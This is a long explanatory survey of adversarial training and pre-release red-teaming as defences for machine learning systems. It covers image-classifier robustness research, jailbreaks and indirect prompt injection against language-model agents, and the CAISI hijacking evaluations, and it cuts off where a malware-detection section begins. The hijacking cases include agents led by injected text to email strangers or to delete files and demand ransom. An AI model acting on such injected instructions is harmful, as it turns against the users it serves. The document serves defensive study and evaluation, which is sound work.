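# Adversarial training and pre-release vulnerability testing as defences against attacks on machine learning systems

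## The two controls and what counts as an unseen attack

Adversarial training and pre-release vulnerability testing are two ways of protecting a machine learning system from people who try to make it fail. Developers train such a system by showing a model many examples and adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs match what they want. In adversarial training, they add attacks to those examples, each paired with the correct response, so that the model learns to withstand them. In pre-release testing, testers look for weaknesses in the finished model, or in the safeguards around it, while the developer still has time to repair them or hold the model back.

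Developers can train only on attacks they can produce, and testers can report only on attacks they tried, but attackers can invent others after release. So the hard question about both controls is how much of the protection carries over to an attack nobody prepared for. Several quite different kinds of attack fit that description, and a defence can do well against one and badly against another.

### How people attack a model

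*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks and defences from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST AI 100-2 E2025), classifies attacks partly by when they happen. In an evasion attack, which happens after training, the attacker alters an input so that the finished model gets it wrong. For example, a few black and white stickers on a stop sign can make a vision system read it as a speed limit sign. The altered input is called an adversarial example. Researchers demonstrated such examples in 2004 against the simple models used in spam filters, and in 2013 two groups independently found an effective way to compute them for neural networks, the layered models behind most current AI.

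Poisoning happens earlier, in the training data. An attacker might send a spam filter junk mail stuffed with ordinary words, so that the filter learns to associate those words with spam and blocks legitimate mail. A more selective version plants a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present. A digit reader with a backdoor might read a 7 as a 0 when the image contains a certain small pattern, but read 7s correctly when the pattern is absent.

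Language models, which reply to text with text, brought two more kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and gets the model to give an answer it would normally refuse to give, for example by asking it to play a character who has no rules. In a prompt injection, the user is usually the victim. For example, somebody sends an email containing a hidden instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger, and the user's AI assistant reads it and follows the instruction. (Vassilev and colleagues call this *indirect* prompt injection; other writers call it agent hijacking.) The attack works because the model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the email as one stream of text, with no reliable separation between what it should obey and what it should only read.

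### What the attacker wants, knows and can change

A defence may stop some attackers and not others, so a claim about a defence needs a threat model, which is a statement of what the attacker wants, knows about the system and can change. A common threat model for image classifiers (models that label pictures) is roughly that the attacker wants any wrong label, knows everything about the model and can change each pixel by no more than a small fixed amount. This threat model is narrow, but testers can check a defence against it.

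An attacker's knowledge depends largely on their access to the model. In the white-box setting, the attacker has full access, including the model's weights, as does anyone who downloads an openly released model. The attacker can use the weights to calculate the gradient, the direction in which to change each pixel so that the model's error grows fastest. Projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard white-box attack, takes a small step in that direction, moves the image back within the permitted limit if the step took it outside, and repeats.

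An attacker who sees only scores, such as 92% for "stop sign", can estimate the same direction by making small changes and watching how the score moves. A label without a score is also enough. The Boundary Attack starts from a picture that the model already gets wrong and gradually moves it towards the original, discarding any step after which the model gets it right. Recent attacks that use only queries typically need fewer than 1,000, according to Vassilev and colleagues. An attacker can also train a substitute model, attack it with full access, and try the results on the real target. The results often transfer because models trained for the same task tend to draw similar boundaries between categories. Keeping the weights secret therefore protects a model less than one might expect.

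Testers often assume full access anyway, to learn the worst case, but real attackers sometimes use simpler methods. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages, fake websites that collect passwords. Among 4,600 samples that the detector's image model had marked as uncertain, the researchers found 100 adversarial examples, which attackers had made by cropping, masking or blurring images, without computing gradients. The face recognition service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its identity checks in the second half of 2020, with masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people. US prosecutors say that a New Jersey man later got fake driver's licences past the service by wearing wigs, a kind of change that a limit on pixel changes does not cover.

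### Where the two controls sit in a model's life

During adversarial training, the developer takes a batch of training examples, runs an attack on the current model to alter them, labels the altered examples correctly and updates the model's weights. Formally, the aim is to minimise the model's error on the worst inputs that the threat model allows. The developer then has to run the attack again, because the old adversarial examples may no longer fool the updated model. For a language model, the training examples might pair a harmful request that uses a jailbreak with a refusal, or an email containing a hidden instruction with an answer that ignores the instruction.

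Pre-release testing comes after at least some of the training and before outsiders get the model. The form that takes the fewest resources is a benchmark, a fixed collection of attacks that anyone can rerun. Examples are HarmBench and JailbreakBench for jailbreaks and AgentDojo for prompt injection. Developers can also generate attacks automatically, without human involvement. One model writes an attack, the target model answers, and a third model judges whether the attack worked. The verdict guides the next attempt.

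Expert red teams are slower but examine more. *Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Machine Learning Components* (Smith, Martinez and colleagues, 2023) sets out a procedure from Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre. The team first agrees on the scope and threat model and recruits people who know both machine learning and the field in which the system will be used. It gathers documents, finds the points where data enters the system, identifies likely weaknesses and attacks them. It then works out how each successful attack would affect the whole system, and writes a report. The procedure covers more than adversarial examples, because an attacker who can edit the configuration file that sets an alarm threshold doesn't need them. Smith and colleagues would also prefer the assessment to begin before deployment, with access to the training data, because most of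 the decisions that went into a system are not visible once it is finished.

Bug bounties pay outsiders for attacks that work. Public competitions also invite outsiders to look for attacks. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST, describes one in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. More than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack AI agents, which are models that use tools and take actions for a user. The agents ran on 13 leading models, and at least one attack succeeded against every model. The remaining form is the government evaluator, such as CAISI or the UK AI Security Institute, and these two have tested models together.

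The two controls interact, which complicates the evidence. A developer who finds a weakness in testing will often train the model on the attacks that exposed it. That is sensible, but repeating the same test then mostly measures whether the model has learned to resist those attacks, and is much weaker evidence of how it will handle new ones.

### Four kinds of unseen attack

If developers train an image classifier on PGD attacks that can change each pixel only slightly, an attack can be new to it in at least four ways.

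1. *New inputs from a known attack algorithm.* The tester runs PGD again, with the same limit, on photographs that were not in the training set.
2. *A new algorithm making the same permitted changes.* The tester keeps the limit and replaces PGD with the Boundary Attack, which searches in a different way and may find mistakes that PGD missed.
3. *A new type of change.* The tester puts stickers on the sign. Most of the picture stays as it was and a few patches change completely, which the limit never allowed.
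4. *An attack designed against the defence.* Suppose that the developers also added a processing step that happens to make the gradient useless, so that PGD has nothing to follow. The attacker studies the step, substitutes a smooth approximation of it when calculating the gradient, and PGD works again. Researchers bypassed several published defences in this way.

The new-inputs test is the least demanding. A model that fails it has more or less memorised its training attacks. A defence can pass both that test and the new-algorithm test and still give no protection against stickers, because its training did not cover them.

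One attack can be of several kinds at once. The approximation trick stays within the pixel limit, so it is a new algorithm as well as an attack designed against the defence, and an attacker who tunes the stickers to a particular defence combines a new type of change with a targeted design. The kinds are harder still to tell apart with language models, because nobody has a good equivalent of the pixel limit for text, but new types of change are easy to recognise. A model that learned to refuse harmful requests in plain English may receive the same request in a rare language, in a cipher, or with the key word drawn as a picture made of keyboard characters. Vassilev and colleagues classify such attacks as "mismatched generalization", in which the input lies outside what the model's safety training covered but within what the model can understand. A more capable model understands more kinds of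 input, so the gap will probably widen unless its safety training keeps pace.

A claim that a defence "generalises to unseen attacks" therefore means little unless the reader knows which kind of unseen attack is meant. The strength of each of the nine cases below depends on which kinds its testers tried.

### What an attack success rate measures

The usual measure is the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts, or of attacked tasks, on which the attacker achieves their goal. For classifiers, researchers more often report robust accuracy, the share of inputs the model still labels correctly when an attacker targets each one within the threat model.

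Attack success rates are often hard to compare. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) treat an observed rate as an estimate of an underlying probability. That probability depends on what counts as success, the range of harmful requests the attacker might make, and the conditions of the attack, such as the attacker's knowledge and resources. If two studies differ on any of these, their rates may estimate different things. The paper gives the analogy of a medical trial that compares three-year survival under the old treatment with two-year survival under the new one. No medical journal would accept that, but they find that similar comparisons are common in red teaming, such as when one team counts the result of a single try and another counts the best of many. Often a program decides whether an attack worked, sometimes only by looking for certain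 phrases in the answer, and its mistakes make the reported rate less accurate.

The number of tries can matter a lot. In CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, testers tried to make an agent carry out five malicious tasks and succeeded 57% of the time on average. When they repeated each attack 25 times, the average rose to 80%. If each try had independently had a 57% chance of success on every task, 25 tries would have succeeded at least once on practically all of them (the chance of 25 failures in a row is 0.43 to the 25th power, less than one in a billion). So some attacks must have failed nearly every time and others almost always worked. The average doesn't show this variation, or how much the tasks differ in harm. One was to send an innocuous email to an untrusted recipient, and another was to copy the user's largest files, delete them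 and demand a ransom.

Low attack success rates deserve the same suspicion. If each independent try has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes a hundred tries has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, and many attackers can easily make that many.

The choice of attack matters more than all this. A static attack is prepared in advance, without reference to the defence under test, while an adaptive attack is designed or optimised against that particular defence. The same CAISI experiment shows how much their success rates can differ. The agent ran on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which resisted the known attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark much better than its predecessor. The strongest of them succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then had red teamers write new attacks for this model, using a random part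 of the tasks in one simulated office environment, and tried them on tasks they had held back. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in three other environments, for banking, travel and workplace chat, which the red teamers had not used when writing them.

Somebody who had seen only the 11% would have judged the model fairly safe. The figure was accurate, but it measured old attacks, and a model can have a low rate on those for several reasons that have little to do with security. The developers may have trained it on those attacks or similar ones. The defence may have disrupted the attacker's search without removing the weakness, as with the useless gradients above. In either case, an attacker who studies the system and adapts to it gets through. Tramèr and colleagues showed this for image classifiers some years ago, when they got around 13 published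 defences by designing an attack for each. A later experiment with 12 published defences for language models had much the same result.

If a static attack often succeeds, the model is weak, because anybody can repeat the attack. A low success rate shows only that attackers will need a different one. A low success rate for adaptive attackers is considerably stronger evidence of robustness, though how much stronger depends on their skill, their access and how long they tried.

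### What the NIST taxonomy concludes about both controls

Vassilev and colleagues are cautiously positive about adversarial training, which they count among three classes of defence against evasion that have proved resilient. The others are randomized smoothing, which takes the most likely answer over many noisy copies of an input and gives a provable guarantee for small changes, and formal verification, which proves properties of the network mathematically but scales poorly to large ones. They write that training against stronger attacks makes a model more resilient. Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs, however, and it takes extra computation to generate fresh attacks throughout training. For models that handle images, sound and text together, the computation may become prohibitive as the combinations multiply. Most of the field's defences also have no proof behind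 them. Developers adopt them because they seem to work, and a new attack can defeat them.

Vassilev and colleagues call testing useful but warn that current methods may underestimate what an attacker with more time, money or luck could find. Test results also go out of date as new attacks appear, developers train the model further and its abilities grow, so they favour continued testing after release. Anyone who proposes a defence should also try to break it themselves, using attacks beyond the known ones. Researchers often skimp on this because it is slow and difficult.

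The taxonomy also cites a theoretical result that if a model has any probability of showing an unwanted behaviour, there are prompts that will bring it out. Training that makes the behaviour rarer without removing it therefore leaves the model open to attack. But such a prompt may still be hard to find. Vassilev and colleagues make roughly this point when they defend pre-release testing, arguing that it can close off many routes and make an attack take more effort than most attackers will put in. Because testing only makes attacks harder, they advise people who build on these models to assume that some will succeed and to limit the damage, for instance by not letting a model that reads untrusted email send any.

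The taxonomy is voluntary guidance. NIST plans to update it every year, but the March 2025 edition was still current in early December 2026.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act turns parts of this into law, with separate rules for two groups of systems. One group is high-risk systems, which include AI for certain sensitive uses, such as biometric identification, and AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. The European Commission's text of *Article 15* requires these systems to be resilient against outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. The technical measures must address data poisoning and adversarial examples "where appropriate", and must suit the circumstances and the risks. The article sets no minimum robust accuracy and does not prescribe adversarial training or any other method. It leaves benchmarks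 and measurement methods to later work, which the Commission is to encourage.

Article 15 does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, an amending law of July 2026, set new dates for the high-risk rules, partly because the technical standards were late. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI under the product laws in Annex I. Most systems already on the market by then will fall under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. However, providers and deployers of high-risk systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

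The other group is general-purpose models with systemic risk, the most capable models, whose failures could cause large-scale harm. Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires their providers to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including by conducting and documenting adversarial testing to find and reduce systemic risks. This requirement has applied since 2 August 2025, and the 2026 amendment did not change that date. Article 55 does not specify whether the attacks must be adaptive or what success rate is too high. Until a European standard exists, providers can show compliance by following an approved code of practice or by persuading the Commission that their own approach is adequate.

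## Image classifiers trained against small pixel changes

Researchers have been training image classifiers on adversarial examples since at least 2014, and others have repeatedly attacked the trained classifiers. Most of this work uses a few public collections of labelled images. MNIST contains handwritten digits. CIFAR-10 contains colour photographs, 32 pixels square, in ten categories such as frogs and trucks. ImageNet contains larger photographs in 1,000 categories.

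Most of the papers also use the threat model described earlier, in which the attacker has full access and can change each colour value only up to a small fixed limit. On the 0 to 255 scale that computers use to store colour, the limit is usually 8 for CIFAR-10 (written 8/255) and 4 for ImageNet. People often don't notice changes of that size.

### The objective, and an example small enough to work by hand

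Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the aim of adversarial training into a formula that later work has largely kept:

> min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is a picture, y its correct label and θ the model's weights. The change δ comes from S, the set of permitted changes, and L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The part in brackets is the attacker's problem, finding the permitted change that causes the largest loss. The developer then chooses the weights that minimise the average of these largest losses.

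The formula covers every change in S, whichever attack produces it. If the loss stays small for all of these changes, no attack that keeps to S can succeed, including one that nobody has invented yet. Developers can't find the exact worst change for a large neural network in reasonable time, so they use an attack that finds a bad change and hope it is close to the worst.

The worst change is easy to find for a very simple model. Suppose a classifier takes two numbers, computes 2 × (first) − 1 × (second) − 0.2, and answers "yes" if the result is positive. For the input (0.3, 0.2), the score is 0.6 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.2, so the answer is "yes". An attacker who may change each number by up to 0.1 lowers the first to 0.2 and raises the second to 0.3. The score falls by 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3, to −0.1, and the answer changes to "no". The attacker can't lower the score further, because each number has already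 moved by the full 0.1 in the direction that lowers it.

If training changes the constant from −0.2 to 0, the score on the original input becomes 0.4. The worst permitted change still lowers it by 0.3, so the answer stays yes, which proves that the classifier is robust to permitted changes to that input. But an attacker can flip the answer by changing only the first number by 0.3, which lowers the score by 0.6 to −0.2. The proof remains valid because it covers only permitted changes.

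When a model has more inputs, much smaller changes to each one are enough to fool it. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) pointed out that if a linear model has n inputs and its weights have average size m, changing every input by ε can move the score by ε × m × n. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values, so tiny shifts in each can add up to a large change in the score. They argued that neural networks are vulnerable for the same reason, since their designers make them behave fairly linearly so that they are easier to train.

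### Training with a single step, and how it fails

This explanation led to the fast gradient sign method, an attack that needs little computation. The attacker calculates the gradient of the loss, ignores how strongly each colour value affects it, and moves every value by the full permitted amount in whichever direction raises the loss. For a linear classifier, this single step produces exactly the worst permitted change.

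Goodfellow and colleagues tested adversarial training on a network that classified MNIST digits. Without it, the network got 89.4% of the attacked digits wrong. They then trained a network on an equal mixture of ordinary and attacked digits, generating new attacks as the weights changed, and the error fell to 17.9%. Two control networks trained on digits with random noise of the same size still got 86.2% and 90.4% wrong, so training on altered images in general was evidently not enough.

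However, the test used the same single-step attack as the training, so of the four kinds of unseen attack, it covered only new inputs. Mądry and colleagues found that when the limit on pixel changes was large, networks trained with a single-step attack had no resistance to a multi-step one.

A network can do well in single-step adversarial training either by becoming robust or by changing its loss surface so that the gradient at the original picture no longer points to changes that would fool it. In the second case, the attack produces weak examples and the loss falls, so the training appears to have succeeded. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) showed that this happens in practice. Single-step attacks on such networks produced "adversarial" pictures that even undefended networks classified easily.

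Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, trained a CIFAR-10 classifier in this way and got 85.18% accuracy on ordinary pictures but 0.00% under a multi-step attack. This failure, which they call catastrophic overfitting, can be sudden. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) describes a run in which accuracy against a multi-step attack dropped sharply at around the thirteenth pass through the training data. Accuracy against the single-step attack used in training jumped at the same time, so a developer who measured only that would have thought the model had improved.

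A small change can make single-step training work. When Wong and colleagues started each training attack from a random point within the allowed pixel change, instead of from the original picture, accuracy under the multi-step attack rose from zero to 44.01%. Increasing the step size from 8/255 to 10/255 raised accuracy to 46.06%, but a step size of 16/255 brought it back to zero. Because small differences in the settings can determine whether the training works, developers need to test the model with a stronger attack.

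### Projected gradient descent

Mądry and colleagues used the stronger attack during training as well. For each CIFAR-10 picture, their version of projected gradient descent (PGD) went as follows:

1. Start from a random point at which no colour value differs from the original by more than 8.
2. Calculate the gradient of the loss with respect to every colour value.
3. Move each value by 2 in the direction that raises the loss.
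4. If a value is now more than 8 away from the original, move it back to the limit.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there have been seven rounds.

The developer then updates the weights using the resulting picture. By Danskin's theorem, a result from optimisation theory, this update reduces the worst-case loss if the attack has found the true maximum and the functions are smooth. Neither condition quite holds for neural networks, but the loss on attacked pictures still fell steadily in these experiments.

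The same paper tested the resulting CIFAR-10 model against several attacks:

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| Single step, full access | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps, full access | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps, full access | 45.8% |
| Gradient attack with a different loss, 30 steps, full access | 46.8% |
| PGD, 7 steps, computed on a separately trained copy | 64.2% |
| PGD, 7 steps, computed on a copy without adversarial training | 86.0% |

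Nearly tripling the number of steps lowered the model's accuracy by about four points, and changing the loss did not lower it further. This is some evidence that the training had taught the model to resist more than one particular attack. The paper also gives a more direct argument, based on running PGD from 100,000 random starting points on each of several pictures. These runs found many different adversarial examples, but with very similar losses. If a much more damaging change had been easy to find, some of the runs should have found it. The paper conjectures that a model trained to resist PGD would resist any attack that relies on gradients.

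The model still failed on more than half of the attacked pictures. It was also less accurate on ordinary pictures than the same network without adversarial training, which scored 95.2%. The method needed a large network. When the researchers trained small networks against PGD, some gave every picture the same label.

### Defences that only hide the gradient

A defence can also beat PGD by making the gradient useless, as the added processing step did in the earlier example. Researchers call this gradient masking. It can happen by accident too, as in single-step training.

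In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from that year's International Conference on Learning Representations, all reported to be robust against attackers with full access. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the researchers broke six of these completely and one partially, within the limits each paper had set for the attacker.

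One of the seven, thermometer encoding, replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. The row changes in jumps as the colour changes, so it has no usable gradient. Its designers built an attack that could handle the jumps, used it for adversarial training, and reported 80% accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 pictures. Athalye and colleagues used the real encoding to classify each picture but substituted a smooth function when calculating the gradient. Their attack reduced accuracy to 30%. In the same study, a model trained with the method of Mądry and colleagues, without the encoding, kept 47% accuracy. Adding the encoding had therefore made the model less robust, apparently because it weakened the attack used in training.

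Another defence resized and padded each picture at random before classifying it. Its designers considered an attack that accounted for many of the random choices, but dismissed it as "computationally impossible". The strongest of their own attacks reduced accuracy to 32.8%. Athalye and colleagues reduced it to zero by averaging the gradient over a sample of the random choices.

They also listed signs that should make a reader suspect masking: a one-step attack beats a many-step attack, an attacker allowed unlimited changes sometimes fails even though they could replace the whole picture, random guessing finds adversarial examples that a gradient search misses, or an attacker with less access does better than one with more. Thermometer encoding showed the last sign in its designers' own results. Pictures computed on a different model reduced its accuracy to 67%, while the full-access attack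 left it at 80%. An attacker with full access could have used the same pictures, so the full-access attack must have been working badly.

The researchers found no such signs in PGD training and couldn't disprove the results Mądry and colleagues had reported for it. This greatly improved the method's reputation, because so many other defences had failed.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Researchers often test their own defences too weakly, so Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tried to automate an adequate minimum test. They traced many of PGD's failures to two causes. First, the tester has to choose a step size, and a poor choice can make the attack fail. Second, when a model is almost certain of its answer, the gradient of the usual loss can be so small that the computer rounds it to zero.

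The AutoAttack test combines four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that start with large steps and halve them when progress stalls. One uses the ordinary loss, and the other uses a loss that depends on the ratios between the model's scores, so that its gradient doesn't vanish when the model is extremely confident. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the label. The fourth, Square Attack, searches at random and uses only the model's scores, which makes it useful when the gradient is masked. The tester has no settings to tune, and a picture counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

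Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models without random components. Robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported for every model but one. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for 8 of those. One model kept 89.48% accuracy under PGD with the ordinary loss but none under PGD with the other loss, which shows why they wanted several attacks. The accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' model fell only three points, from 47.04% to 44.04%.

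RobustBench is a public leaderboard that grew out of these tests. As of April 2026, the best model in its CIFAR-10 table classified 93.68% of ordinary pictures correctly and 73.71% of attacked ones. An ordinarily trained model scored 94.78% on ordinary pictures and 0.0% on attacked ones. The best model dates from 2024, so progress at the top of this table seems to have stalled. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories, the highest accuracy on attacked pictures was 42.66%.

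A standard test also gives designers a target, so a model may do better on it than against other attacks. MeanSparse adds a component to an adversarially trained model. The resulting model had 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack, which would have put it first in the RobustBench ranking, but an attack that used a smooth approximation of the new component reduced this to 73.10%. Another model's accuracy fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when testers added attack images computed on the model it was based on. RobustBench treats AutoAttack and attacks adapted to a particular model as complementary, and ranks models by the lowest accuracy anyone has found. This makes the ranking more trustworthy, but a model that nobody has attacked individually may still look more robust than it is.

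The 30 robust ImageNet models that Bunzel (2026) took from RobustBench for *VanillaBench* had an average robust accuracy of 46.69% against pixel changes of up to 4/255. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) retested RobustBench models on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, and eleven of them scored between 38.8% and 53.6% under AutoAttack. Other models have scored higher. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) trained a much larger model on web images and beat the previous ImageNet record by 11.4 points.

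The eleven models were 2.3 to 6.0 percentage points less accurate under AutoAttack than under a 100-step PGD attack. For models of this sort, the protection from adversarial training seems to extend to other algorithms as long as the attacker makes the same permitted changes. A new algorithm still finds some adversarial examples that PGD missed, but it doesn't defeat the defence, whereas new algorithms defeated most of the defences that masked their gradients.

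### What a proof adds

Attacks can only lower the estimate of a model's robust accuracy, and they can't rule out a better attack. Certified defences prove that no permitted change can alter the label of a particular picture. In the two-number example, the proof was that a score of 0.4 can't fall by more than 0.3. For neural networks, developers calculate a cautious limit on how far each layer's output can move, or use randomized smoothing, whose guarantee is statistical. One verified CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench has a proven robust accuracy of 32.24%, and AutoAttack leaves it with 32.64%, so the true figure lies between the two. But its accuracy on ordinary pictures is only 44.73%. Proofs work much better on the simpler MNIST digits, where Croce and Hein cite a model with a proven 93.32%. They judged in 2020 that certified defences could not yet compete with adversarial training on CIFAR-10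 when the permitted changes were large. Nothing on the leaderboard contradicts this, though the verified model there dates from the same year. A proof about small pixel changes also doesn't cover rotated pictures.

### The cost in accuracy and computation, and a possible ceiling

Papers on robust models usually report their accuracy on ordinary pictures, but seldom what the same network would have scored without adversarial training. Bunzel calculated this difference for RobustBench models. On average, robust models were less accurate than ordinary models of the same or a similar design by 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 17.5 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. About half of the models across all the datasets had no published figure for their exact design, so Bunzel used the figure for a related design. With exact matches only, the CIFAR-100 gap shrinks to 14.0 points and the other two hardly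 change. The robust model was more accurate in only two of 184 comparisons, each time by less than half a point.

On ImageNet, adversarially trained models were on average 17.9 points less accurate on ordinary pictures than the best ordinary model of any design. This comparison is fair for a company choosing between the two, but it exaggerates the effect of adversarial training, because the best ordinary models are also larger and have seen more data. The loss of accuracy has shrunk over time. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models average 93.65% on ordinary pictures, within about six points of the best ordinary model.

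The extra computation depends mainly on the number of steps in the attack, because each step needs another gradient. Wong and colleagues estimate that training with an attack of N steps is typically N times slower than ordinary training. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues put the figure at nine times for the usual ten-step attack. Better engineering has greatly reduced training time. Mądry and colleagues' original training took about 80 hours. Using seven-step PGD and general methods for speeding up training, Wong and colleagues reached 50.69% robust accuracy in 69 minutes on a different network. Their single-step version reached 46.06% in 12 minutes.

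Whether more computation would solve the problem is the subject of the study by Bartoldson and colleagues, who trained the model that now leads the CIFAR-10 table. They first trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million weights, on up to 100 million artificial pictures. Then they fitted a formula of roughly this form:

> loss = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

N is the number of weights and D the number of training pictures. The first two terms shrink as N and D increase, but E does not. The quality of the artificial pictures affects B and E, so the researchers could also estimate the effect of an unlimited supply of perfect ones. They predict that robust accuracy would still level off near 90%. Their best model used more than 10^21 arithmetic operations. Reaching human performance with the same methods would take about 10^30 operations, or around 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best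 graphics processors available at the time.

They also showed people some of the attacked pictures that had fooled their best model, and estimate from this small study that people too would score only about 90% under AutoAttack. In roughly a tenth of cases, the attack had changed the tiny picture so much that the original label no longer fit. For example, a person might reasonably not see a horse in a picture labelled "horse". A score of 100% is therefore impossible on a benchmark that marks such answers wrong, and the benchmark somewhat exaggerates the gap between today's models and people.

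The estimate of 10^30 operations deserves some scepticism, because it extrapolates to about a billion times the compute of the largest training run it is based on. It also assumes that training methods stay the same, which the researchers don't expect, and they call for better algorithms and network designs. Still, going from 74% to 90% by scale alone looks hopeless, even for images 32 pixels wide and a single narrow kind of change.

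### Changes that the training left out

All the figures so far are for attackers who keep to an ℓ∞ limit, which caps the largest change to any single colour value. An ℓ1 limit caps the total size of all the changes, so the attacker can alter a few values drastically if the rest stay almost the same. An ℓ2 limit caps the ordinary geometric distance between the original picture and the altered one.

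The two-number classifier suggests why a defence against one type of attack may not help against another. Under an ℓ∞ limit, the damage depends on the sum of the sizes of the weights, 2 + 1 = 3. Under an ℓ1 limit, it depends on the largest weight, 2, because the attacker puts the whole change into the most influential input. A developer can protect a linear model against the first attack by relying on a few strongly predictive inputs, and against the second by spreading the weight over many weaker ones, but these aims sometimes conflict.

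Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that such a conflict must arise in a simple statistical setting, then looked for it in real classifiers. They trained models on several types of change at once, using either the most damaging attack on each picture or all of the attacks. In one CIFAR-10 experiment, the attacker could change every colour value by up to 4/255 or make changes that added up to no more than 2000/255. The second limit allows about eight of the 3,072 values to go from black to full brightness. The first allows a much larger total change, but only if it is spread across many values, so training on one type leaves out many of the changes that the other permits.

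None of the models trained on several types of attack matched the models trained on a single type when tested against that type. On MNIST, training against ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks together gave only about 50% accuracy. Tramèr and Boneh traced this to gradient masking, which had weakened the attacks used in training, much as it did with thermometer encoding. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) points out that Tramèr and Boneh did not mention restarting their attacks from different random points, which might have lowered the accuracies further.

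So a developer who knows which types of change to expect can train on all of them, with some loss of robustness to each. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019), Kang, Sun and colleagues introduced ImageNet-UA, a benchmark for cases where the developer doesn't know, which tests models on attacks absent from their training. They invented four of these attacks. In one, the attacker covers the photograph with artificial snow and adjusts the flakes until the model misclassifies it. They found that the defences of the time gave little robustness to unforeseen attacks, and that the usual ℓ∞ test was a narrow measure of how a model would perform against them. Max Kaufmann led a later edition of the benchmark, which added many more attacks.

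One response is to train on a much broader set of changes. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) proposes letting the attacker make any change that people would not notice. There is no exact formula for what people notice, so the paper uses LPIPS, which measures the difference between two pictures by comparing a neural network's internal activity on each. The attacker looks for the most damaging picture within a fixed LPIPS distance of the original, and the developer trains on what the attacker finds. The paper tests the resulting models on five types of attack not used in training, including recolouring and small distortions of shape. When the attacker could use whichever of the five worked best on each picture, perceptual training gave more than twice the accuracy of the next best method.

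This is the most encouraging result on new types of change, and it makes sense because the changes used in training overlap with many specific attacks. But accuracy can double and still be low. The method also has the faults of its measure, a neural network that may rate some changes differently from people. And it doesn't address changes that people can easily see, such as a sticker on a stop sign.

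The network's design also makes some difference to robustness. Vision transformers, a common type of image model, usually begin by cutting a picture into square patches. In experiments on ImageNet, Singh, Croce and Hein replaced this first stage with a few layers that scan small overlapping regions. Although the models had trained only on ℓ∞ changes, the new first stage also made them more resistant to ℓ1 and ℓ2 changes. The gain is useful, but all three types are still small changes to pixels.

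More recent work has mostly tried to reduce the computation that broad training needs or to test it more widely. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) describes the main options for developers who want protection against several known attacks. They can pick an attack at random for each round of training, or pick more often the attacks to which the model is currently weakest. They can also run every attack in every round and combine the results, but this takes a great deal of computation when there are many attacks. A model that resists both ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks also gets some protection against the ℓ2 attacks in between, according to work that *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) discusses, which gives developers a shortcut for the three limits above. No similar shortcut is known for snow, recolouring or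 attacks not yet invented.

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) uses 23 types of change across six datasets to test models trained only on ℓ∞ attacks. Twelve of these types combine the four AutoAttack methods with each of the three limits, and the rest are common disturbances that no attacker designed. The results may not predict how a model will perform outside the laboratory. The paper cites an earlier finding that, among models trained from scratch, resistance to artificial disturbances is only weakly related to performance on photographs that differ naturally from the training set.

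Developers can also wait until a new attack appears and then train the model further on it, but the model remains vulnerable to that attack until the retraining is finished. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* finds that simple retraining on the new attack makes the model less robust to the old ones. It proposes adding a penalty during training that limits how far an attack can move the model's output scores, which helps preserve the earlier protection.

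## Malware detectors trained on disguised malware

Researchers who train image classifiers can choose how much an attacker may change a picture. An attacker who disguises malware, which is software written to do harm, is limited to changes that leave the file able to run and do its harm.

### How a learned detector works

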